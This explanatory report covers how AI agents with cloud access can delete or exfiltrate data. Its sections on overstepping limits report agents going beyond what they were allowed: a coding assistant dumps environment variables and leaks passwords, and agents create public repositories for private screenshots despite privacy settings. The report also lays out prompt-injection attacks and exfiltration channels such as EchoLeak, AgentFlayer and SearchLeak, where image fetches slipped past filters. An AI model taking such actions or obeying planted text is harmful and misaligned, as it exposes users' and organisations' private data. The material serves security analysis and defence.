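# Unauthorised deletion and exfiltration of data by AI agents with access to cloud storage and services

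## What agents, tool calls and permissions are

A language model with access to someone's files, mailboxes, databases or cloud accounts can delete or exfiltrate data without authorisation. Deletion here means removing data that its owner meant to keep, and exfiltration means transferring data to a party not entitled to it. Both can happen through access that a person granted deliberately, without anyone stealing a password or breaking into the service.

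An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and making tool calls, often many in a row. A tool call is a structured request, such as to read a file, send a message or delete a record, that ordinary software carries out for the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a rising share that take actions.

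### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to "summarise the contracts in my shared folder", and the folder is in a cloud storage service such as Google Drive or SharePoint. The user had earlier switched on a connector, which lets an agent use an outside service. To do this, the user signed in to the storage service and approved a set of permissions. The service then issued a token, a credential that a program presents instead of a password. Every token has a scope, which is the set of operations and resources it permits. Here the scope might be read access to all of the user's files.

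The agent's software first assembles the text that the model will read: the user's request, any standing instructions from the company that runs the agent, and a list of the available tools. Many agents get this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data sources to agents. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The July 2026 specification allows, but does not require, the program that offers the tools to vary the list according to the caller's scopes, which are the permissions attached to its access token (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An agent with a read-only token might therefore never receive a delete tool.

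The model now produces a tool call. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* gives an example that contains little more than a label marking it as a tool call, the name of a search tool and one search word. For the contracts, the call would name a file-listing tool and give the folder's identifier. The call is only text, so nothing has happened to any file yet. A separate program, which *Bounded Agents* (2026) calls the "execution layer", has to carry out the call by passing it to a local function, a cloud service or an MCP server.

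In this case, the execution layer attaches the token and sends the request to the storage service's API, the interface through which other programs use the service. The service checks that the token is genuine and has not expired, that its scope includes listing files, and that this user may open this folder. It should also check that the token was meant for this service, and the Model Context Protocol requires clients to name the intended service when they request a token. If the checks pass, the service returns the file names.

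The agent's software adds the names to the text in front of the model, and the model produces its next call. With three contracts in the folder, the job might take four calls, one to list the files and one to read each of them, before the model writes its summary. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write each step of such a loop as

a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

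where a_t is the action at step t, f is the language model, p is the user's prompt, Tr_{t−1} is the record of all earlier actions and the results they returned, and M_t is whatever memory the agent keeps between tasks. The sign ~ means that the action is a random draw from the probabilities that the model assigns, so the same request need not lead to the same calls twice. The text of the contracts enters the formula through Tr, and it bears on the next action just as the user's own sentence does. If one of the contracts contains a line addressed to the agent, that line can change what the agent does next.

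### What a valid token proves

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what the caller may do. In the example, the token lets the storage service authenticate the agent's software as a program acting for this user, and the scope lets it authorise a read. Neither the token nor the scope records that the user wanted a summary of some contracts.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a valid token proves that a request comes from a known program, but not that the operation fits the current task or that the data should go to the recipient. A scope such as "files.read" doesn't specify a purpose, the relevant documents, a limit on the number of calls, or an expiry when the task ends. If the model read the contracts and then tried to open the user's payroll files, the service would receive the same token with the same scope and return those files too.

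The same holds for deletion once the scope includes write access. Siu and colleagues compare two character-for-character identical calls to delete a particular file. In one case, the user asked for a clean-up and the file is rubbish. In the other, the call destroys data that the user wanted. The cases differ in context, which the framework defines as six items: the user's prompt, the history of the task, the agent's memory, the state of the outside systems, the set of authenticated sources, and a graph of who may access what. Sign-in procedures and ordinary access control deal with the last two. The storage service never receives the prompt, the history or the memory, which stay on the agent's side.

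Telling a service which task a person has approved would be of limited help, because Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary in which the service could receive that task and enforce it. There is a more fundamental difficulty on the agent's side, because judging a tool call properly requires knowing which piece of text caused it. Siu and colleagues treat this as an open problem in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and say that current methods give only coarse approximations.

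Some connections involve no exchange of scopes at all. Authorisation is optional in the Model Context Protocol, and a tool server that communicates with the agent over standard input and output should take its credentials from the local environment instead. The agent's access then depends on which credentials happen to be there.

### Two harms and their usual definitions

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) describes an adversary who gets sensitive information into the inputs of a tool that can write, so that the data goes to an inbox, document or server the adversary controls while the action looks legitimate. Variants include sending an email, editing a document, updating a customer record and generating an image. A read-only scope on the contracts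 folder therefore does not prevent exfiltration if the agent also has an email tool, because the agent can read a contract with one tool and put the text into a message with the other.

Its counterpart for deletion is AML.T0101, MITRE's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. The adversary destroys files through an agent's tool that can change data, either on particular systems or across a network, and so interrupts the services that depend on those files. A tool call that deletes or overwrites data is known as a destructive call. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) dates the exfiltration entry to 30 September 2025 and the destruction entry to 25 November 2025. It rates both "Realized", while many neighbouring entries are rated only "Demonstrated" or "Feasible".

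These definitions come from a catalogue of attacks, and each involves an adversary. AML.T0101 therefore doesn't cover an agent that wipes a folder because it misunderstood its user, even though the owner loses the same files. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a security community, uses a broader category. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025), drawn up with more than 100 contributors, includes a risk called "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" (ASI02). Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists its causes as unsafe chaining of tools, ambiguous instructions and manipulated tool outputs. TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025), adds over-privilege, meaning more permission than the task needs. An ambiguous instruction requires no attacker, and Microsoft notes that a system can be "working as designed" and still take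 steps that a person would be unlikely to approve.

### Planted instructions and mistaken judgement

ASI02 groups two different causes together. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants text in a document, email or web page, and the agent reads it and treats it as an instruction. In other cases, the agent misjudges what its task requires without any outside interference. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes flaws inside the agent from attacks by outside adversaries, with a further group for problems that arise when the agent interacts with tools and other agents.

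Siu and colleagues illustrate both causes with everyday tasks. An agent summarising customer emails follows an instruction planted in one of them to send all customer data to an outside address. A cooking assistant asked for a recipe and its ingredients widens its own task by also putting a new frying pan in the basket, because the recipe recommends a brand. In another example, the user only wants suggestions for dinner, but the assistant looks through the user's medical records for dietary restrictions. It has permission to open the records and is still working on dinner, but the task did not call for that step.

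The causes are sometimes hard to tell apart. Agents have to follow some instructions from strangers, such as the oven temperature in a recipe. Siu and colleagues therefore count a case as indirect prompt injection only if the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action fails to serve the user's task. One of their own examples does not fit this rule well. A recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use, and they call this a violation. But paying for the ingredients serves the task, and their formal condition allows any action that does. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that contain no commands and instead give an agent false evidence, so that it reaches the harmful decision by its own reasoning. In some of the cases that MITRE's exfiltration entry covers, the tool itself is malicious and the agent has done nothing unusual.

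The distinction affects which protections work. A filter that looks for suspicious commands in incoming documents cannot stop an agent that deletes the wrong folder without any such command, whereas an access token without delete permission prevents the deletion whatever the cause.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers knew a version of this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and the staff let it write to any file in its home directory so that it could save them. That directory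 also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers an obvious fix, making the compiler refuse file names in its home directory, but some users might have good reason to write there, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. He attributes the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own permission for the statistics and the customer's for the debugging output, and being unable to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it.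 Under that scheme, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but cannot give it one for the billing records without already holding one.

The parallel with agents is close when an attacker plants instructions for them to follow. Xu and colleagues describe the agent as a deputy that uses the user's privileges, which is why a small lapse in following instructions can cause a real transaction. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It distinguishes this from token theft, in which an attacker copies a credential and uses it from elsewhere. Services can make a stolen token useless by requiring proof that the caller holds a matching key, but a confused agent passes that test because it is the rightful holder.

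Surapani and colleagues describe a modern case. A user gives an agent read-only permission to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking the agent to make a payment or forward some data. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but does not pass on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential, so it carries out the request.

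They also list three ways in which the comparison fails. Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, and a programmer could in principle have found every place where it wrote a file, whereas an agent's choices depend on its prompt and partly on chance. Tymshare had two sources of authority to keep apart, but an agent's authority may pass through a user, a company, several sub-agents and an outside service. The Tymshare customer typed a file name where the compiler expected one, while the hostile request to an agent arrives inside material that the agent was supposed to read.

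This last difference weakens Hardy's solution. His compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so each could use its own capability. A language model, as Xu and colleagues explain, works from a single stream of mixed text with no verifiable mark of which parts carry authority, and it picks the tool itself. Capabilities still help by withholding dangerous powers. For example, an agent that holds only a read capability for the contracts cannot delete them. But *DelegateGuard* (2026), which presents such a system for agents, also proves that if a destination is both permitted and visible to outsiders, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends can prevent a leak through it.

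Not all writers on agents use Hardy's term "confused deputy" in the same way. Siu and colleagues reserve it for an agent that has access its user lacks, as when an employee asks for everyone's salary and the agent fetches the figures with its own administrative rights. The shared folder example would not qualify, since the user can already open the contracts, and planted text in one of them would count as indirect prompt injection. On either usage, an agent that deletes the contracts because it misread the request is not a confused deputy, because nobody tricked it into misusing its authority and the user's own permissions covered the deletion.

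## How planted text redirects an agent with valid access

Greshake and colleagues described and named indirect prompt injection in 2023. It differs from direct injection, in which the attacker types the hostile instruction into the chat.

### From a planted sentence to a tool call

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model Claude Fable 5.1, describes an attacker who sends a user an email containing a hidden request to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user later asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent fetches the messages, including the attacker's.

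The model reads these messages in one sequence with the user's request and the company's standing instructions, and the attacker's request appears there as ordinary text. If the model follows that request, it calls the tool that sends mail, and the service sends the messages because this user is allowed to send mail.

Developers label the parts of the sequence, for instance by marking where a tool's result begins and ends, and train models to give such results less authority. But the model processes the labels in the same way as the rest of the sequence, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Language models lack the firmer protection that older software has against a similar problem. A program can send a database its command first and the customer's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

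In an essay quoted by Willison (2025), the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe weaknesses in the obvious remedies for planted text. Attackers can copy the markers that separate data from instructions. If the model ranks instructions by importance, attackers can claim a high rank for theirs, and if a second model is added to help, they can attack that model too. If an agent keeps a memory, a summary of the conversation may also carry the planted text into later tasks.

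This argument shows that labels are not dependable, but they may still help. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 study by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, acknowledges that marking untrusted text and training models against known attacks reduce the danger somewhat. The damage from a successful injection depends on the agent's tools. An agent that can only summarise web pages can produce a bad summary, whereas one that can also send email or run commands can leak or delete data.

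### Planted text on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Most of these are static pages from the English-speaking web, such as blogs and forums. A simple search for typical phrases mostly found articles about prompt injection, so after collecting pages with known phrases, Google used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on each page and had people check what remained.

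Many of the instructions were harmless. Some site owners played pranks, such as asking AI assistants to change their tone, and others wanted certain context to appear in any summary of their page. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors. Some sites tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several websites with instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine.

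Google considered the theft attempts unsophisticated and the deletion example it examined unlikely to succeed. Most seemed to come from individual site owners running experiments or pranks, and few used the exfiltration methods that researchers had published in 2025. But the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not say how many pages this involved, so the rise could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The company expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more capable and attackers can use agents to automate their work.

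The security company Forcepoint published a similar study in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found attempts at financial fraud, including a page with full details of a PayPal payment for any agent able to make one. It also found the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. That fits poorly with Google's description of individual pranksters, although neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

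Unit 42 sorted the planted texts found in records from Palo Alto Networks' security systems by what the attacker wanted. In the largest group, 28.6%, the attacker only wanted the AI to produce irrelevant output. Data destruction was second at 14.2%, followed by attempts to get past AI content moderation at 9.5%. The methods were mostly simple. In 37.8% of cases the text was in plain view on the page, and 85.2% relied on persuasion, such as posing as a security update or a compliance check.

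The most elaborate page that Unit 42 describes advertised a scam product and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported attack of its kind on an AI ad-review system, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a reviewer in use.

The 14.2% figure for data destruction is a share of planted texts and can't be used to estimate how much data was lost. Unit 42 had little information about which attacks succeeded, so it rated their severity by the attacker's intent. One page it rated critical contained a single hidden instruction to delete the AI's database. An agent without access to a database could not have carried it out.

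A planted line causes harm only if an agent visits the page, its software keeps the line when converting the page to text, the model follows the instruction, and the agent has a tool and the permissions to carry it out. Counts of web pages containing planted text don't measure whether these conditions are met, so they can't show how many attacks have succeeded, if any. They also leave out emails and shared documents, the channels researchers used in the EchoLeak and AgentFlayer demonstrations, which the next section covers.

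### The Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of the Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding agent to the editor Visual Studio Code. According to *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, the extension's build system held an inappropriately scoped token for the code-hosting service GitHub. The attacker used this token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

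The code would run when the extension started and call the command-line version of Amazon Q, according to Vulners' *CVE-2025-8217 Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code*. This would have started the agent on the programmer's own machine. AWS's bulletin does not state what the agent was supposed to do there.

The code had a syntax error and failed to run. AWS inspected it and concluded that it had not changed any services or customer environments. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told customers to stop using the old version. When AWS first published its bulletin on 23 July, it mentioned only an attempted code change that did not affect end users. Two days later, it updated the bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had been released with the extension.

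The hostile material came with the agent's own software, not in a document the agent read during a task, so this was not a typical indirect injection. A filter for incoming emails and web pages would have missed it. A programming mistake by the attacker protected customers, and nothing in AWS's account suggests that a permission check would have stopped the code if it had run.

### How often attacks succeed in tests

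Developers and outside testers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. AgentDojo, a 2024 suite of simulated office and banking tasks, was an early standard test, but current tests use harder attacks. The rate depends heavily on who is attacking, how many attempts they get and which safeguards are running.

The security company Gray Swan built one widely used benchmark with British and US government AI institutes and several model developers. The attacks in it come from public competitions, such as the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on, in which participants write attacks against leading models. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that transferred well between models. They cover 37 scenarios in which the attacker wants an irreversible harmful action, such as exfiltrating or destroying private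 data.

In the September 2026 results Anthropic published, an attacker succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The earlier Claude Fable 5 had rates of 0.6% and 6.5%. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate at 15 attempts, 9.2%, and most fell between 24% and 53%. The Claude models ran without their special safeguards against injection, while the others ran as their developers offer them to the public, with or without such safeguards. Anthropic left out models that the competitors had attacked directly, because attacks tailored to a model raise its rate.

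Anthropic warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also reports tests with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the same scenarios it will later attack. Anthropic's browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an older Claude model. The added safeguards in the table are detectors that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program also checks the agent's outgoing calls. A later section covers this type of defence.

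| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Successes without added safeguards | Successes with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, newest version of Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, in 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, in 2 of 14 scenarios |
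| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, in 10 of 110 scenarios | None |

The high coding figure comes from a safeguard in Fable 5.1. A classifier detects requests with risky cybersecurity content and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It redirected about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through these rather than the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safeguard therefore increased the risk from planted text, and users are exposed to that risk because the redirection is part of the product. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

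Anthropic considers the coding test much easier for the attacker than real conditions. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are fair reasons not to treat the 56.87% success rate as a forecast. But the previous version of Shade succeeded in only 9.26% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios. The difference came from a better attacker, so a low score may only mean that nobody has built a good enough attacker yet.

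OpenAI found a similar gap with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. In a replica of a competition arena from Dziemian and colleagues, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attackers.

OpenAI's later models have low failure rates when hostile text arrives directly through the chat and higher ones when it arrives through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, the security vendor NeuralTrust quotes robustness scores of 1.000 for connectors and 0.910 for function calls (tool calls). If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about 9% of those on function calls succeeded. OpenAI describes its newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

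### Repeated exposure

An agent that works through mailboxes and shared folders may meet planted text many times. If each document with planted text has a probability p of redirecting the agent, and the documents are independent of each other, the probability of at least one success in n documents is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 1% and n = 100, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the success rate p is 0.1%, the probability is about 10% for 100 documents and reaches 63% at 1,000. Only documents with planted text count towards n, so reading 100 ordinary contracts doesn't create this risk.

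The assumption of independence is doubtful, and the published tests give some evidence against it. In the browser test without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If these successes had been spread at random, about 26 of the 110 scenarios would have had at least one, but all 29 occurred in just 10 scenarios.

Older results for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same thing more strongly. VentureBeat reports that when this model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts were independent, 20 would almost certainly have been enough to produce a success. The 78.6% figure matches success in 11 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later screen test also has 14 scenarios, so the attacker probably failed every time in the other three.

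If the probability of success varies between situations, repeating attempts within a situation produces at least one success less often than the formula predicts from the average probability. Suppose that 1% of planted documents always work on a certain agent and the rest never do. An attacker who sends the same document 100 times has a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that the formula predicts. With 100 different documents, each drawn independently, the chance is 63%.

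The risk also increases when one attempt or task affects later ones. Shade's training lets it learn from failed attacks, and human attackers can learn from them too, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. If an agent saves planted text in its memory, a single document can influence many later tasks.

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim. At a success rate of 1%, such an email would redirect ten agents on average. If the outcomes are independent, the actual number will usually be close to ten. If all thousand agents use the same model with the same settings, most such emails may fail everywhere and a few may work on nearly every agent. A company that gives all its staff the same agent is closer to the second case, so one email could expose most of its mailboxes.

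## How data leaves through connected services

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The attacker can plant text in that content that makes the agent collect the data and send it to them. An agent that follows the planted text can't leak private data if it has no access to it or no way to send it out.

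### Why removing one condition is enough

Suppose an agent can search a company's shared folders, read incoming email and send messages. An attacker emails a request for the latest contracts, and the agent finds them and sends them back. If the company stops the agent from sending anything outside, the agent may still collect the contracts, but only the user sees its answer. If the agent reads nothing that outsiders can write, the attacker can't get the request to it. If the agent has no access to private data, it may follow the request but has nothing valuable to send.

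In practice, the conditions are hard to separate. Removing an agent's access to folders still leaves it the mailbox, which is also private, and Willison points out that a mailbox is a perfect source of untrusted content because anyone can write to it. He cites GitHub's official MCP server as one tool that met all three conditions. It could read public issues (problem reports that an attacker can file), open private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that could carry the private data out. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different suppliers, so a user can bring all three conditions together by switching on one more connector, even if no supplier has made a mistake.

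The argument applies only to theft through planted text. A planted instruction can still make an agent delete files when it has no way to send data out, and an agent that never reads untrusted text can still publish private data by mistake, as several did in 2026.

### Channels out of a service

Some channels depend on software that fetches web addresses. An address can include extra text after the name of the site, and the site's server can log the full address of every request. If an agent writes an address with a password in it and any program requests that address, the owner of the server can get the password. Chat programs often make such requests automatically when the agent's answer includes an image, because the browser has to fetch the image to display it. A link in the answer can send data in the same way, but only if the user clicks it.

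An agent that can browse the web can itself make the request that carries data out. In *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. Hidden text on a web page led the agent to collect credentials and code, then open a malicious site in its browser. In another demonstration, called ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature find sensitive data in a connected Gmail inbox and visit an attacker's web address with the data included in it. The attack succeeded in every repeated test, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Because the request came from the provider's servers, the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its own machines might not record it.

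Data can also leave through ordinary write operations, such as sending mail, sharing a file with an outside account or updating a record that outsiders can read. These operations look normal in the service's log unless someone checks the recipient and the content.

A read-only scope blocks write operations but not automatic fetching. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send email on its own, yet researchers got data out of it through an image. Automatic fetching is usually easier to block than sending email, because most users lose little if an assistant stops displaying images from unknown sites, while an agent that manages someone's correspondence has to be able to send mail.

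### EchoLeak, AgentFlayer and SearchLeak

Security companies demonstrated three attacks of this kind on widely used assistants in 2025 and 2026. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports the work of Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* covers ChatGPT's connectors, and *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) reports a finding by Varonis Threat Labs. All three companies sell security products, and Ravia's article advertises one meant to stop this type of attack.

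| | EchoLeak | AgentFlayer | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product and date of publication | Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | ChatGPT connectors, August 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, June 2026 |
| Access the assistant held | The user's mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint sites and Teams chats | Google Drive in the demonstration | The user's mailbox, calendar, OneDrive and SharePoint files |
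| Action needed from the user | A question that led Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email | Uploading the attacker's document and asking for a summary | One click on a link to a Microsoft site |
| Channel | Automatically fetched image, relayed by Teams | Automatically fetched image on a cloud storage service | Automatically fetched image, relayed by Bing |
| Data within reach | Anything in Copilot's context, including chat history and retrieved files | Anything the connected service let ChatGPT search | Anything Copilot could search for that user |
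| Fix | Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025 | Zenity Labs mentions none after its attack | Microsoft changed its servers |
| Known use by real attackers | None | Zenity Labs mentions none | None |

Researchers call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the user does nothing beyond using Copilot normally. It bypassed three of Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier looked for planted instructions, but Aim Labs worded its email as a request to a human reader and never mentioned AI. Copilot removed outside links and images from its answers, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, so it passed the data to the researchers' server.

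Ravia believes that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration" from a production AI system. They describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches, but EchoLeak was also a demonstration with no confirmed victims. Willison, commenting on *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* in June 2025, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and his list goes back to ChatGPT in April 2023. Ravia makes a narrower claim, that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious document or could extract only very restricted data, and this holds up better.

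Zenity Labs also calls AgentFlayer a zero-click attack, although the victim has to upload the attacker's file. This is plausible, since people upload documents from strangers to get a summary, but it requires more from the victim than EchoLeak did. OpenAI already checked image addresses before displaying images, and the check blocked the researchers' first attempt. However, the check accepted images hosted on a well-known cloud storage service, and the researchers could read the extracted data in that service's request logs. The demonstration extracted API keys, which are credentials for other services, from the victim's Google Drive.

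In SearchLeak, the attacker put instructions in a link to Copilot's search page, which accepted a query as part of its web address. Clicking the link submitted the query as the victim's own request, and the model treated it as instructions. Labelling outside documents as untrusted would not have helped, because the attacker's text did not come from an email or document. Anti-phishing filters were also unlikely to block the link, because it led to a real Microsoft site.

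Microsoft made images in Copilot's answers harmless only after an answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the safeguard took effect. Bing was on the list of approved sites, and its image search fetched the outside address.

Taler's published example copies the title of an email. That alone could be serious, because titles sometimes contain login codes that remain valid for a few minutes. The report's longer list of data at risk, including salaries and acquisition plans, is based on what Copilot can search. The list does not show that an attacker could get entire files out through an image address.

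### The disputed severity scores

SearchLeak is tracked as CVE-2026-42824. Reports disagree about its score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) gives a score of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The security company NopalCyber also attributes 7.5 to the NVD, but The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* gives 6.5 for both Microsoft and the NVD. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "10/10 critical". Microsoft did label it critical, but on its own severity scale, which is separate from CVSS.

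The scores of 6.5 and 7.5 probably differ because only the lower one counts the victim's click as required user interaction. The copy of the vulnerability record in OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) has Microsoft's 6.5 and counts the click. The copy on STAR Labs' page of the same name (2026) has 7.5 and no required interaction. The other inputs to the base score are the same. For a flaw of this kind, CVSS adds a number for how easy the attack is to a number for its impact. Without user interaction, the sum is about 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5. Requiring a click reduces the first number to about 2.8, and the total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5.

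The attack Varonis demonstrated needs a click, so the score of 6.5 fits it better. STAR Labs also describes the flaw as missing authentication, whereas Microsoft's advisory (2026) lists it as command injection. A revised record or a copying error could explain both differences.

EchoLeak also has two scores, but for a different reason. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) lists a score of 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the NVD, both assuming no user interaction. Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker affect resources beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, while the NVD judged that it did neither. The 2.8-point gap between EchoLeak's 9.3 and SearchLeak's 6.5 is therefore partly due to scoring decisions, and it falls to one point if the NVD's score is used for EchoLeak.

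### Other attacks on Copilot

*Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes an earlier one-click attack by Varonis on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that also began with a legitimate Microsoft link. Varonis reported it in August 2025 and Microsoft fixed it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Taler was surprised that the technique also worked in Enterprise Search, which was supposed to have additional safeguards.

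The United Nations University (UNU) describes another one-click attack on Copilot Personal, called CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301), with a CVSS score of 8.8. Varonis researchers found the weakness by repeatedly asking Copilot why it had blocked an action, and Copilot's explanations showed them how to get round its defences.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can expose private data with only two of Willison's conditions, access to the data and a way to send it out. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published on the news site TechRadar in November 2026, describes a coding assistant doing a routine code review. The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and often include passwords. This exposed passwords that were in use. The assistant reported leaking production passwords and human resources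 tokens after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions.

TechRadar tagged the article with NordLayer, which sells business network security, and AI Scout, a NordLayer product. If the account came from NordLayer, the company had a commercial interest in publicising it. The assistant's admission is weak evidence by itself, because language models can generate false accounts of their own actions. Records of the tool calls would be better evidence of what the assistant read and where the passwords went.

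Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, describes how coding agents leaked screenshots. Developers had asked the agents to attach screenshots to their proposed changes to help colleagues review them. GitHub lets people upload images through a web browser, but the agents used a text-based tool that couldn't do this. Many agents instead put the screenshots in a public repository, where anyone could see them, not only the reviewers.

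Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. In one case, an agent at a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees created a public repository in a developer's personal account and posted screenshots of an internal billing screen. The screenshots included a utility company's billing records, which were still public when Glow contacted the manufacturer. In 93% of cases, the images were in an employee's account, so an audit of the company's own GitHub account would have missed them.

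The practice also spread between agents. At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and applied it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with descriptions of unreleased features.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 5. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the project was private and that reviewers would not be able to see images stored in it, and concluded that it should create a new public repository. It had the information needed to recognise the problem, but treated the privacy setting as an obstacle to displaying the images.

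Glow sells security software for AI on employees' computers, so it benefits from attention to leaks that companies' existing tools miss. Its figures may include some images that people published themselves. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and Glow says only that agents found and used it at several large organisations. But the reproduction and the detailed cases are good evidence that agents publish images without planted text.

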